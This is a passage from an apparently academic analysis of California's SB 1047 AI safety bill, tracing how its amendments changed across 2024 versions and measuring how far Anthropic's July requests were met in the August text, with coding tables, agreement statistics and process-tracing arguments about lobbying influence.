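Another amendment shows the sponsors' involvement. The June 5 text counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The staff objected that the law might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could have used a knife just as easily. They reported that, "according to the author and sponsors", the clause was meant to address information available elsewhere, such as online. The committee rewrote it to exclude harms from publicly accessible information. The sponsors evidently knew the original clause's purpose and discussed it with the staff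 or with Wiener. This is better evidence that they were involved in a particular provision than their press statements are, though they may have been explaining wording that someone else wrote.

The committee also let the Frontier Model Division change the computing threshold starting in 2027, because staff thought nobody could tell whether 10^26 would remain the right figure. The best models of the time used about a tenth as much computing power, and the European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25. The bill's threshold would be too high if these smaller models became dangerous, and too low if models at 10^26 proved harmless. Only the Legislature could change the $100 million cost test. To supervise the Division, the committee added a five-member board with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community.

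The committee replaced the 25 percent threshold for fine-tuning with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much computing power would become the developer of a new covered model. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold rose slightly, from 25 to 30 percent of the computing power used to train it. For one trained with 10^27, it fell from 25 to 3 percent, so responsibility would pass to the new developer after much less fine-tuning.

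The staff doubted that the new figure was low enough. They cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and OpenAI's own statement that fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples. The staff estimated that those examples came to roughly 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer. An outsider could therefore make a safe model unsafe while the original developer was still responsible for it. The staff proposed letting the Division revise the figure later. They did not explain why a fixed number had replaced the percentage.

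Two other changes in the draft had no explanation of their own, and both favoured developers. The spring versions had barred developers without an exemption from beginning to train a model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The committee's draft deleted this ban, though developers still needed a protocol giving reasonable assurance that they would not produce a model that posed such a risk. The draft also replaced the duty to "implement all covered guidance" with a duty to "consider" guidance from NIST, the Division and other standards bodies. The marked-up text therefore shows a more mixed result than the staff's headings, which suggest that the June 20 version mostly tightened the bill.

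### How a complaint led to a stricter bill

The limited duty exemption shows how looking only at whether lawmakers responded to a complaint can mislead. The February version required developers to decide before training whether they could make a positive safety determination, which freed a model from most of the bill's other duties. The April 16 version made this decision optional and, more accurately, called the result a "limited duty exemption".

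That change looks like a search and replace. The definition stayed nearly the same, one "positive safety determination" remained in a rule about testing, and another sentence now began with the ungrammatical "Upon making a limited duty exemption". The April 30 version corrected both errors. They suggest that whoever made the April 16 change renamed the provision without much rethinking of how it worked.

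The June 5 version made the exemption easier to claim. Instead of having to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, a developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that it did not, which under a new definition did not mean full or practical certainty. The same version also introduced a broken cross-reference. A developer could qualify by showing that a model would do worse than a safe one on the benchmarks "relevant under subdivision (f)", but subdivision (f), the definition of a covered model, no longer mentioned benchmarks because the performance test had been removed.

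The California Chamber of Commerce still objected. In the letter quoted by the Privacy Committee's staff, it argued that a developer had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until it had decided that the exemption applied. The Chamber said this put developers in "a perpetual catch-22" and prevented them from training frontier models altogether. The letter uses the "reasonable assurance" standard for the exemption, so it must date from after June 5, or at least from after its author had seen that version's wording. The Chamber also wrote that the bill "still" made the decision impossible, so it had probably raised the point before.

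The Chamber was right that it would have been very hard to show that an untrained model lacked dangerous capabilities. This would have made it hard to claim the exemption before training, but the Chamber presented it as a ban on training. The bill let developers train without an exemption if they protected the model, prepared a shutdown capability, wrote a safety and security protocol and met the other conditions, including the rule against training while an unreasonable risk remained. They could also test the finished model and claim the exemption then.

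The staff agreed that the provision was confusing, since it asked developers to assess a model "before it exists". The committee abolished the exemption rather than keeping it and moving the whole assessment to after training. From June 20, the bill required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol, assess the model's risks and put safeguards in place, including developers who might earlier have certified that their models were harmless.

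The Chamber cannot have wanted this change, because it opposed the bill as too burdensome and the committee used its argument to remove the main way of avoiding the burden. If the complaint caused the change, the Chamber made the bill worse by its own standards. The complaint may not have been the cause, though, because the staff also gave a reason that didn't come from the Chamber. They wrote that the bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, so it made "little sense" to exempt some of them completely. If they believed this, they might have removed the exemption without any letter and quoted the Chamber because an opponent's argument helped their case.

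The Chamber had more success with the shutdown rule. In the same letter, it complained that the June 5 exclusions were "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and did not go far enough. The committee replaced them with a short definition that covered the training of a model, the model itself, and any derivatives "controlled by a developer". Staff explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into their hardware instead of the model, and would not have to shut down derivatives outside their control. The committee did not adopt the Chamber's further argument that liability should rest with the user who intended harm. A tally of complaints that the committee addressed would count the exemption and the shutdown rule equally, although the change to the exemption hurt the Chamber's members and the change to the shutdown rule helped them.

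### Audits in June and July

The audit rules changed even faster. The spring versions required a developer without an exemption to arrange audits of its protocol, using outsiders only "as appropriate". The June 20 version included the Privacy Committee's requirement that, starting in 2028, a developer obtain a certificate of compliance before using or releasing a model.

The July 3 version dropped the requirement, added two weeks earlier, that developers obtain a certificate before release. It required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The Division would issue guidance on good auditing but would not accredit auditors. Auditors now had to report more information, including a detailed assessment of the developer's compliance and internal controls, but they had less power to hold up a release.

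The June 20 version closely matched the Future of Life Institute's request for certified auditors, but the July 3 version had independent audits without the certification. Any claim that a group got what it wanted should specify which version of the bill it refers to, because the next version may make the claim out of date.

The July version also fixed a flaw that the Privacy Committee's staff had pointed out in their own amendment. They had worried that the exception for publicly accessible information might apply even if the information had originally come from another advanced AI. The new text required it to be accessible "from sources other than a covered model". Together, the versions and the analysis are fairly strong evidence that the staff's concern led to this wording, particularly as Wiener had agreed to keep working on the clause, but they don't show who wrote it.

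### Who asked, and what happened before printing

Hermansson and Cross suggest that edit distance can measure an actor's success when researchers know who was responsible for each version of a text. In their EU example, the Council and the Parliament each had their own version, so it was clear whose wording had survived. The versions of SB 1047 all come from the Legislature, and a single version can combine requests from a committee, the author, a sponsor and an opponent. The software can find every change between the May 16 and June 5 versions, but it can't show who wanted each one.

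The printed versions also leave out whatever happened between them. If Wiener had offered a weaker exemption on June 10 and the committee had rejected it a day later, the June 20 text would be the same. The shortest set of edits between two versions may not be the one a drafter made. If someone deleted a section and wrote a new one from scratch, the program may find enough shared words to show it as a light revision.

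The Privacy Committee's draft is a rare record of the text before it was printed. It required developers to assess whether a model could reasonably cause a critical harm, and to take steps to prevent it from "causing" one. In the version printed two days after the hearing, both provisions read "causing or enabling". The addition made it clearer that developers also had to consider people who might use a model to do harm. The committee did not mention the change in its explanation.

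The words "causing or" most likely came from a drafter making the language consistent, since the draft already used "causing or enabling" elsewhere. The printed text also has "causing or enabling or potentially causing or enabling the creation of covered model derivatives", where the draft had only "enabling or potentially enabling". Someone seems to have inserted "causing or" wherever "enabling" stood alone, even where it added nothing. Without the draft, anyone comparing the June 5 and June 20 versions would have credited those words to the committee's published proposal.

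## Matching Anthropic's requests to the August 2024 text

The version of SB 1047 printed on August 19, 2024 rewrote much of the bill. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) had sent a seven-page letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, asking for six main changes and nine minor ones. Anthropic makes the Claude AI models and was one of the few companies the bill would have regulated. Its requests are specific enough to check against the bill line by line, and some cite section numbers. This comparison measures preference attainment, meaning how closely the text matches what Anthropic asked for, but it can't show whether Anthropic influenced the changes.

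In this support-if-amended letter, Anthropic promised to support SB 1047 if lawmakers made all the listed changes. If they made only some, Anthropic said it "may or may not" support the bill.

Most of Anthropic's requests follow from one argument. Anthropic accepted that developers should have a safety and security protocol, but it objected to pre-harm enforcement, in which the state takes a developer to court over the protocol before anything has gone wrong. It thought safety testing was too young a field for that. It pointed out that its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch under the policy still revealed many ambiguities. Under Anthropic's alternative, developers would write and publish their own protocols, and the state would mainly check that they did so honestly. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer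 would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. A weakness of this plan is that it relies on companies fearing liability, but a catastrophe could cost far more than a company can pay.

### Setting the rules first

Someone who already believes that AI companies gutted the bill will tend to read a half-granted request as granted. Someone who thinks the companies got too little will do the opposite. It helps to fix the rules before looking at the August text. The coding below uses these:

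- Each bullet point in Anthropic's list is one request, even if it contains two or three demands. Complaints elsewhere in the letter don't count.
- The comparison runs from the July 3 version, which was the one in print when Anthropic wrote, to the August 19 version.
- A request is met if the new text makes the whole change, in any words. It is partly met if the text makes some of the change, and unmet if it makes none.
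- Only the change itself matters, not the reason Anthropic gave for it.
- A new duty that Anthropic didn't ask for does not lower the mark for a request. It goes on a separate list of changes that the letter doesn't explain.

The coder next finds the provision each request concerned in both the July and August texts. This is easy when Anthropic named a section, as it did for pricing, but harder when lawmakers dealt with the problem elsewhere in the bill, so the coder has to read the whole August text. CalMatters reproduces both versions, and the enrolled bill has the August wording on all fifteen points.

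| List | What Anthropic asked for | July 3 text | August 19 text | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties for any violation from 2026; injunctions only after harm or with imminent risk | Main penalties on developers only after harm or with imminent risk; injunctions for any violation | Partly met |
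| Main | Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging "reasonable care" after a catastrophe | Similar factors, but only in jury instructions that the Frontier Model Division would propose | Protocol's quality is one of four factors in judging reasonable care | Met |
| Main | Abolish the Division; let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds for covered models | Division updates the computing thresholds | No Division; the agency updates the computing thresholds, up or down | Partly met |
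| Main | Delete the rules on uniform pricing | Public price schedules for covered models and computing clusters | Deleted | Met |
| Main | Delete the rules on identifying cloud customers | Cluster operators collect identity, payment and access records | Same records, with a new option for corporate contact details | Unmet |
| Main | Limit whistleblower protection to false statements about a protocol and failure to follow it | Covers any breach of the developer's safety duties, and unreasonable risk from any AI model | Same scope | Unmet |
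| Minor | Expect less precision and reproducibility in tests | Protocol names specific tests and results before training, in enough detail to repeat | Protocol describes a procedure before training; developer records repeatable detail before release | Partly met |
| Minor | Make clear that outsiders can test a model that the developer has not yet tested | Assessment must come before any use | Assessment need not come before use for training or reasonable evaluation | Met |
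| Minor | Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Yearly certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance | Met |
| Minor | Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm"; remove the catch-all category | No such exclusion; catch-all for comparably grave harms | Same on both points | Unmet |
| Minor | Publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it with the Division | Copy goes to the Division; no duty to publish | Developer publishes a redacted copy and keeps the full one until five years after the model is withdrawn | Met |
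| Minor | Remove whistleblower requirements that mention "any contractor or subcontractor" | Contractors give notices, run a reporting process and may not retaliate | Developers handle notices and reporting; contractors still may not retaliate | Partly met |
| Minor | Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | 3 × 10^25 operations, at any cost | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Partly met |
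| Minor | Replace deletion of a model with "full securing" | Courts may order deletion | No mention of deletion or of full securing | Partly met |
| Minor | Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | Unmet |

The 15-day period came back in a later California law, SB 53, but in August 2024 it got nowhere.

### The marks that took some judgment

The August text narrowed the use of penalties before harm occurred and widened the use of injunctions. In July, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for any violation from 2026 on, but a court could grant an injunction only over a model that had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. In August, that condition moved from injunctions to penalties. A developer that broke a rule without doing harm or creating an imminent risk no longer faced a penalty of up to 10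 percent of the cost of its training compute, but a court could now order it to comply. Calvin, whose Action Fund sponsored the bill, defended the change by arguing that injunctions would still be hard to get, because California courts grant them only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury.

Anthropic was willing to let the state act against a developer that failed to publish a protocol or made false statements about it, even before any harm occurred. Under the August text, such a developer would normally have faced an injunction but not the percentage penalty, so the bill was arguably gentler than the company's proposal on this point. It was tougher on injunctions, which could enforce every duty in the bill. The result was therefore not simply a midpoint between the July text and the request. The limiting words did not come from Anthropic's letter. The list of harms had been in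 the injunction clause since at least June 20, and the August text does not contain Anthropic's narrower phrase, "imminent, catastrophic risks".

The clause on reasonable care gave the company what it asked for, but again most of the wording predated the letter. The June 20 version required the Division to propose jury instructions that considered the protocol a developer had "faithfully implemented", and whether it was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of other developers. The July 3 version kept the comparison and dropped "faithfully implemented". Both phrases are in the August clause, so whoever drafted it probably had the June text at hand. The main change was that the factors now applied directly to any dispute about reasonable care. In the earlier versions, a state office had to work them into proposed jury instructions, which the courts could decline to adopt.

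One run of eight words does appear in both Anthropic's letter and the August clause, which opens with "In determining whether the developer exercised reasonable care". The match is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because "determining whether the defendant exercised reasonable care" is a stock phrase in legal writing about negligence, and replacing "defendant" with "developer" is the obvious adaptation.

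Under the rules above, Anthropic's request about the Frontier Model Division counts as only partly met. Anthropic wanted the existing Government Operations Agency to be able to raise the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million so that the bill would cover fewer models over time. The August text let the agency lower the computing threshold as well as raise it, and gave it no power over the $100 million figure. The agency also took over the Division's job of issuing safety guidance. Many people who read only the opening words of the request would mark it as met, because the Division disappeared.

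### A $10 million figure that changed its meaning

The fine-tuning threshold shows why a matching number is not enough. In its letter, Anthropic proposed that someone who fine-tuned a model should become responsible for a new one after spending $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's training cost, whichever was greater. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so 10 percent would always have been the greater amount, and in practice Anthropic was asking for a 10 percent threshold.

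The August text adopted the $10 million and left out the 10 percent. For someone fine-tuning a $1 billion model, the threshold would have been $100 million under the letter's formula but was $10 million under the August text, which also required that the work take at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The two thresholds are close only for the cheapest covered models. The request still counts as partly met, because the July text had no cost test at all and Anthropic had wanted an objective and predictable one. Calvin gave a different reason for the new figure, protecting open-source developers, and stressed that no agency could change it.

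The change introduced a drafting error that remained in the enrolled bill. The same cost clause went into two definitions. It makes sense in the definition of a covered model, where fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million creates a new covered model. But the California Legislature's text also refers to fine-tuning that "exceeds" $10 million in the definition of a "covered model derivative", which was supposed to catch smaller modifications. Read literally, the bill usually treated a copy that someone fine-tuned for $1 million as neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. Probably nobody asked for this, and the drafter seems to have pasted the same phrase into both definitions without reversing it in the second.

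### Contractors, testing and deletion

The August text partly met Anthropic's request on contractors, though a search for exact words would suggest it met the request in full. Anthropic objected to whistleblower requirements that referred to "any contractor or subcontractor", which it thought might include food vendors. That phrase occurs three times in the July text of the whistleblower section and not once in the August text. The August version also relieved contractors of two duties by requiring the developer to notify their workers of their rights and let them use its own reporting process. But it still barred "a contractor or subcontractor" from silencing employees or retaliating against them.

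Anthropic had feared that precise testing rules would lock the industry into poor practices, and had said that nobody could describe every test before a training run lasting months. Lawmakers accepted the point about timing. The August text moved the detailed record of tests and results to the period before release and required it only "as and when reasonably possible". But the record still had to let outsiders repeat the procedure.

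Anthropic's request about external testing concerned what it called a potential catch-22. The July text required a developer to assess a model before "using" it, but running a model to assess it is a way of using it. The California Chamber of Commerce had used the same expression in June about a different provision, the limited duty exemption. The August text solved the problem by exempting use "exclusively related to" training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law.

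It is harder to judge whether Anthropic got what it asked for on deletion. In place of the remedies it disliked, it wanted courts to order "full securing", which meant deleting every copy of a model's weights except a minimal number kept under very strong security. The August text no longer mentioned deletion or shutdown as remedies, but it offered no substitute. A court with a general power to grant injunctions might still have ordered deletion or shutdown.

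The request about critical harm is unmet because both parts of the definition that Anthropic objected to stayed the same. The August version did add a clause elsewhere that suspended the developer's duties where they would "strictly conflict" with a federal contract. This could have helped a company that supplied the military, but it would not have stopped a state court from treating the results of an authorised military operation as a critical harm, which was the risk Anthropic had described. A generous coder might still call the request partly met.

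### Counting the results

Of the six main requests, two were met, two partly met and two unmet. Of the nine minor ones, three were met, four partly met and two unmet. In total, five were met, six partly met and four unmet. Turning these counts into a score also requires deciding how much a partly met request is worth and whether a main request counts for more than a minor one.

| Way of counting | Points | Share |
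|---|---|---|
| Half a point for partly met; all requests equal | 8 of 15 | 53% |
| Half a point for partly met; main requests count double | 11 of 21 | 52% |
| Nothing for partly met; all requests equal | 5 of 15 | 33% |
| Nothing for partly met; main requests count double | 7 of 21 | 33% |
| Full point for partly met; all requests equal | 11 of 15 | 73% |

The weights hardly change this letter's score, because the main requests did about as well as the minor ones. Weights would matter for a company that won every small point and lost the large ones. Splitting requests also makes little difference. If the requests on the Division, testing, critical harm and deletion each count as two, the score is 10.5 out of 19, or 55 percent.

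Six of the fifteen requests are marked "partly met", so a coder who counts them as met rather than unmet raises the score by 40 percentage points without changing any judgment about the bill. Working from the same table, one article could report that Anthropic got a third of what it wanted and another that it got nearly three quarters.

Disagreement about individual marks widens the range further. Four of them could reasonably be different:

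- The Division request could be met, since the Division was gone.
- The contractor request could be met, since the words Anthropic quoted were gone.
- The request about critical harm could be partly met, because of the clause on federal contracts.
- The request about publishing protocols could be only partly met. Developers had to keep the full protocol for longer than five years if the model stayed available, and the Attorney General could ask to see it.

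The score falls to 4 out of 15 (27 percent) with the least generous marks and no points for partly met requests. It rises to 12 out of 15 (80 percent) with the most generous marks and a full point for each partly met request.

The usual safeguard is to have two people code the letter separately and report how often they agree. If a second coder differed on exactly those four marks, the two would agree on 11 of 15 requests, or 73 percent, and the second coder's half-point score would be 60 percent. Given how often each coder used each mark, they would agree on about 35 percent of requests by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, is (0.73 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.59. That is moderate agreement, good enough to show that the coding isn't arbitrary but not to support fine comparisons between, say, a company that scored 53 percent and one that scored 60.

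Publishing the table is more informative than publishing the score. A reader who thinks the Attorney General's power to sue was the most important part of the bill can look at that row and ignore the one about perjury.

### Anthropic's "halfway" verdict

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sent Governor Newsom a second letter on August 21. In it, the company described the bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). It now believed that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it wasn't certain. It did not say that it supported the bill, and its July letter did not oblige it to.

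The half-point score of 53 percent is close to Anthropic's "halfway", but the match depends on giving half a point to each partly met request, which is only a convention. "Halfway" also need not refer to a count. Anthropic may have been thinking of how heavy the remaining duties were. It wrote that its worries about innovation were "greatly reduced" and that the remaining burdens were probably manageable, which suggests that it cared more about the requests it had won than about those it had lost. If the requests are weighted that way, the bill had moved more than halfway.

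The details are a better test than the total. Anthropic said that lawmakers had not addressed customer identification, the short deadline for reporting incidents or the breadth of whistleblower protection, and the table marks all three as unmet. Anthropic agreed that the Division was gone but complained that some of its powers had passed to the Government Operations Agency, which supports marking that request as partly met. It called pre-harm enforcement "substantially narrowed". It did not discuss the new fine-tuning threshold, full securing or the definition of critical harm.

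Anthropic's letter to Newsom seems inconsistent with the printed versions of the bill on one point. The company wrote that the Attorney General "retains" broad authority to enforce the whole bill through injunctions before any harm has occurred. But the July text had allowed injunctions only after harm or when a risk was imminent, so lawmakers had widened this power. Anthropic may have meant the state's overall power to sue early, which had shrunk. Anyone who relied on the letter alone would conclude that lawmakers had left the injunction power in place, not that they had just expanded it.

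Anthropic was not a neutral judge either, because it had a reason to dwell on the changes it didn't get. It was telling the governor what to watch for if he signed the bill, and it urged him to avoid overreach in the areas it still disliked.

### August changes that the letter doesn't explain

Matching a letter to a bill also leaves a remainder, the changes that correspond to none of the requests. In August 2024 the remainder was large, and much of it made the bill stricter:

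- Yearly outside audits were to begin in 2026 instead of 2028.
- The Government Operations Agency had to write binding rules for auditors, where the Division would only have issued guidance.
- Auditors who knowingly made a material misrepresentation faced civil penalties, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations.
- Developers had to publish redacted audit reports, and auditors gained a right to see unredacted material.
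- The ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk had applied to commercial or public use. It now applied to any use except training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance, and so reached a model that a company kept for its own staff.
- The exception for harms caused with public information shrank to information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably get.
- The cyberattack clause in the definition of critical harm now covered a model that carried out an attack itself. In July it had covered only models that gave "precise instructions" for one.

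Anthropic is a very unlikely source for the audit changes. Its July list did not mention audits, and in August it listed the new auditing rules first among its remaining concerns. Someone else must have wanted them, or at least thought they were a fair exchange for the concessions. The Future of Life Institute, for example, had asked in the spring for mandatory independent audits.

The stricter audits may also be a side effect of abolishing the Division, which Anthropic did request. Without the Division, no state office would routinely receive and review developers' full protocols. Calvin wrote that auditing would help ensure that companies used redactions appropriately, which had not been an issue while the Division was due to receive the full protocols. If auditors took over some of the Division's work, the two changes were parts of one bargain, which a table that treats each request separately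 can't show.

Other unexplained changes loosened the bill. A developer now had to send out a revised protocol within 30 days instead of 10 business days, and only if the revision was material. In the release ban, the July text's "can cause or enable" a critical harm became "will" cause or "materially enable" one. Developers could remind employees of their whistleblower rights once a year instead of every six months. Cluster operators that broke the customer rules faced a penalty of at most $50,000 for a first violation, instead of one based on a percentage of a model's training cost.

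Two of the looser changes addressed complaints that Anthropic had made in the body of its letter but left off its list. It had criticised the requirement that testing give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, and the August text replaced that standard with "reasonable care" throughout. It had also objected to new powers for the Labor Commissioner, and the August text removed the Commissioner's right to sue over whistleblower violations. Counting these complaints as requests would raise the company's score. But Anthropic had also complained that developers must "consider" guidance from state agencies, and that duty stayed. Only the listed requests are counted, because a coder who looks for extra ones after reading the August text will tend to find those that succeeded.

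Some changes did not clearly make the bill stricter or looser. The Board of Frontier Models, originally meant to supervise the Division, remained after the Division was removed. It grew from five members to nine, with seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and the agency's regulations and guidance needed its approval. Responsibility for CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, moved from consultants hired by the Department of Technology to a 14-member consortium.

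Calvin's overview gives reasons for many of the August amendments, but it is not a full record of them. It covers the binding rules and the penalties for auditors but omits the change that made audits start two years earlier, arguably the most costly of the stricter changes for developers. It describes CalCompute as moving to the University of California, but the bill required only "reasonable efforts" to put it there. It also lists the public release of whistleblower complaints as an August amendment, but the July text already allowed that, and the August amendments added the rule on redacting them.

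The version printed on August 22 changed only the Board. None of Anthropic's requests concerned the Board's membership, so all fifteen marks stay the same. The Speaker of the Assembly's two appointees now had to be academics with expertise in AI. Members could not take instructions from anyone else or have a financial interest in a company the Board regulated. One seat was still reserved for the AI industry, but the rule on financial interests would probably have excluded anyone who held shares in a leading developer.

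The auditor provisions in the California Legislature's enrolled bill contain two wrong cross-references. They refer auditors to regulations under subdivision (d) of the section on the agency's powers, but the auditing regulations are in subdivision (e). The penalty for misrepresentation cites paragraph (6) of the audit rules, which is about publishing reports, but the ban on misrepresentation is in paragraph (7). This second error did little practical damage, because the same penalty clause also covered auditors who intentionally broke the other audit rules. Both references are one step too early, as if someone had inserted new text above the provisions they were meant to cite. The dates are also inconsistent, since audits would begin in January 2026 but the binding rules for auditors were not due until January 2027. These errors suggest that an earlier draft of the August amendments had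 the provisions in a different order, and such a draft might show at what stage the auditor rules were added.

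## Why a granted request does not prove influence

News reports in August 2024 attributed much of the weakening of SB 1047 to Anthropic. TechCrunch wrote that lawmakers "bent slightly" to pressure from Silicon Valley by adding amendments from Anthropic and other opponents, in a story that Slashdot reposted as *California Weakens Bill To Prevent AI Disasters Before Final Vote*. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* attributed the new limit on the Attorney General's lawsuits to the company. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that supported the bill, said much the same. These accounts are not fully independent, because Consumer Watchdog cited TechCrunch and Silicon Republic quoted a statement that Wiener gave to TechCrunch.

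Other critics blamed leading companies in general. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) quoted Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who said the changes were mostly "optics" meant "to appease a couple of leading AI companies".

The August text at least partly met 11 of Anthropic's 15 requests, which is consistent with both accounts. It is also consistent with Wiener making some of the same changes to save money, keep a promise to a committee or satisfy somebody else.

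### How process tracing works

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single event that nobody can rerun or compare with many similar ones. The researcher lists rival explanations and asks what records should exist if each were true, and how surprising those records would be if it were false.

A letter can't have caused an amendment that lawmakers settled before it arrived. Political scientists call this kind of check a hoop test, meaning that an explanation must pass it to remain possible. Passing proves little, because many other letters may also have arrived in time. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very hard to explain any other way, such as an email in which a senator's aide pastes a company's paragraph into a draft. Finding one nearly proves influence, but the lack of one doesn't rule it out, because most such emails never become public.

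Bayes' rule puts the second question into numbers:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the explanation is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose there was a 90 percent chance that the Frontier Model Division would disappear if Anthropic's request carried weight, and a 60 percent chance that it would disappear anyway. The ratio of the two is 1.5, so someone who started at even odds should move only to 60 percent confidence that the request mattered. If the second chance was 10 percent instead, the ratio is 9 and the confidence rises to 90 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that the result depends mostly on how likely the change was without the company. That likelihood depends on T₀, the same unobservable text that defines influence.

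Rival explanations can also both be true. The state's budget may have made Wiener willing to drop the Division, and Anthropic's letter may have persuaded him to do it.

### What Wiener had promised in June

The best evidence of what Wiener planned before Anthropic's letter comes from the hearing on June 18, five weeks earlier. The transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), shows that he accepted the committee's amendments and confirmed that he would keep working on several other areas. The staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) lists six commitments. One, to bring terminology in line with industry standards, is too vague to check. The other five appear below.

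| Promise in June | What followed | What Anthropic requested in July |
|---|---|---|
| Restructure enforcement with the Assembly Judiciary Committee | New enforcement section on July 3; penalties limited in August | Less enforcement before harm |
| Expand whistleblower protection | Broader protection on July 3, with the same scope in August | Narrower protection |
| Place CalCompute in the state's university system | August text calls for "reasonable efforts" to do so | Nothing |
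| Flesh out the Board of Frontier Models | Nine members instead of five in August | Nothing |
| Refine the exception for publicly accessible information | Narrower exception in July and again in August | Nothing |

Several August changes therefore originated in June or earlier. Calvin, the sponsor's lawyer, listed the CalCompute move under "Open-source" in his overview and explained it as help for open-source and academic researchers. Anyone who had only his overview would credit those researchers with winning the change in August, but the committee had already secured the promise two months earlier. The researchers may still have been the first to ask the committee for it.

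The whistleblower promise directly conflicted with what Anthropic wanted, and Anthropic lost. This is only one case, but it suggests Wiener's earlier commitments limited what he could give the company.

### The Frontier Model Division

Anthropic asked lawmakers to abolish the Division on July 23. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce had already raised concerns at the June hearing about the Division and its "expanded authority to change the threshold for a covered model", which the committee had just proposed. The Division also cost money, and it was removed in the committee that reviews what bills cost.

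The committee staff who reported the estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year also wrote that California's main budget, the General Fund, faced a structural deficit in the tens of billions of dollars over the next several years. CalMatters reproduces their analysis, and KQED also mentioned the "massive budget deficit" in its August coverage of the bill.

If cost was the reason, the bill's other expensive project, CalCompute, should have shrunk too, and it did. The Department of Technology expected CalCompute to cost about $7.5 million in the first year and $7.4 million a year afterwards. Under the July text, the department had to create a computing cluster. Under the August text, a consortium would instead draw up a framework for one, and only if the Legislature provided the money. The committee mentioned no such condition in its analysis of the July version. Anthropic's letter doesn't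 explain this change, because the company made no request about CalCompute.

The budget explanation also has weaknesses. The July version let the Division charge fees to cover its reasonable costs. If five developers split $10 million, each would pay $2 million, or 2 percent of the minimum computing cost of a single covered model. The committee's staff counted the whole amount against the General Fund and didn't mention the fees, so members may have thought the Division would cost the state more than it needed to. The August text also didn't remove all the costs. The Government Operations Agency now had to support a larger Board and write binding rules for auditors, which the floor staff said would cost an "unknown but potentially significant amount".

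Two details are only weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill. The company had suggested giving the Government Operations Agency the power to change the thresholds, and the agency received it. But the Division had been part of that agency since June, so the agency was the obvious body to take over the power. Anthropic had also addressed its letter to the chair of the Appropriations Committee, where the Division was removed. But this was the last committee to hear the bill, so a company seeking changes would have written to it, and a state trying to save money would have made its cuts there.

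Wiener's words are better evidence of Anthropic's influence. He told the Lawfare podcast that the Division had caused "a lot of concern and anxiety in some quarters" and that he was "not wedded to that". He then connected its removal with an Anthropic amendment. Calvin's written explanation cited "stakeholders who worried about excessive institutional overhead", which could mean Anthropic, the trade associations or a budget committee. Anthropic's letter probably helped to remove the Division, but Wiener had other reasons to drop it and little attachment to it, so he might well have dropped it anyway.

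### Penalties before any harm

Wiener promised to restructure the bill's enforcement provisions weeks before Anthropic made its request. At first, this seems like a good reason to doubt that the company had much to do with the August change.

However, Wiener had already delivered a rewrite by then. The Judiciary Committee's staff had found several legal defects in the June text. It required courts to disregard corporate structures that developers might use to avoid liability but gave no legal standard for doing so, and it allowed punitive damages "in a somewhat confusing manner". For the hearing on July 2, he offered to replace the whole section. The new section dealt with these problems and still let the Attorney General seek a penalty for any violation from 2026 on, even if no one had been harmed. So the restructuring he had promised explains the July text but not the limit on penalties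 that appeared in August.

The June hearing also suggests that Wiener wasn't planning such a limit. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what harm there would be in waiting until the risks were better known. Wiener answered that the technology industry always tells legislators to do nothing "until after all sorts of harm has happened", and cited data privacy as a case where waiting had turned out badly. He was defending early legislation in general, not the penalty clause, but his answer makes it unlikely that he was looking for a reason to tie penalties to harm.

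Other opponents had objected to the bill's penalties and liability. Daylami called the penalties "severe". Y Combinator, writing for dozens of AI startups, argued that people who misuse a model should be responsible for the misuse. BSA, a software trade group, wanted the bill to concentrate on high-risk uses. But in the committee staff's quotations and summaries, none of them asked the state to withhold penalties until a model had caused harm or was about to. Anthropic did ask for something close to that, and the change came three weeks later.

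Lawmakers also widened the use of injunctions in the same clause, which fits less well with Anthropic's influence because the company had not requested that change and later complained about it. Wiener appears to have given up early penalties in exchange for broader court orders. Of the four changes examined here, the limit on penalties is still the strongest evidence that Anthropic influenced the text.

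### The fine-tuning threshold

Calvin presented the permanent $10 million threshold for fine-tuning as protection for open-source developers. If he was right, we would expect open-source developers, academics or startups to have asked for something like it.

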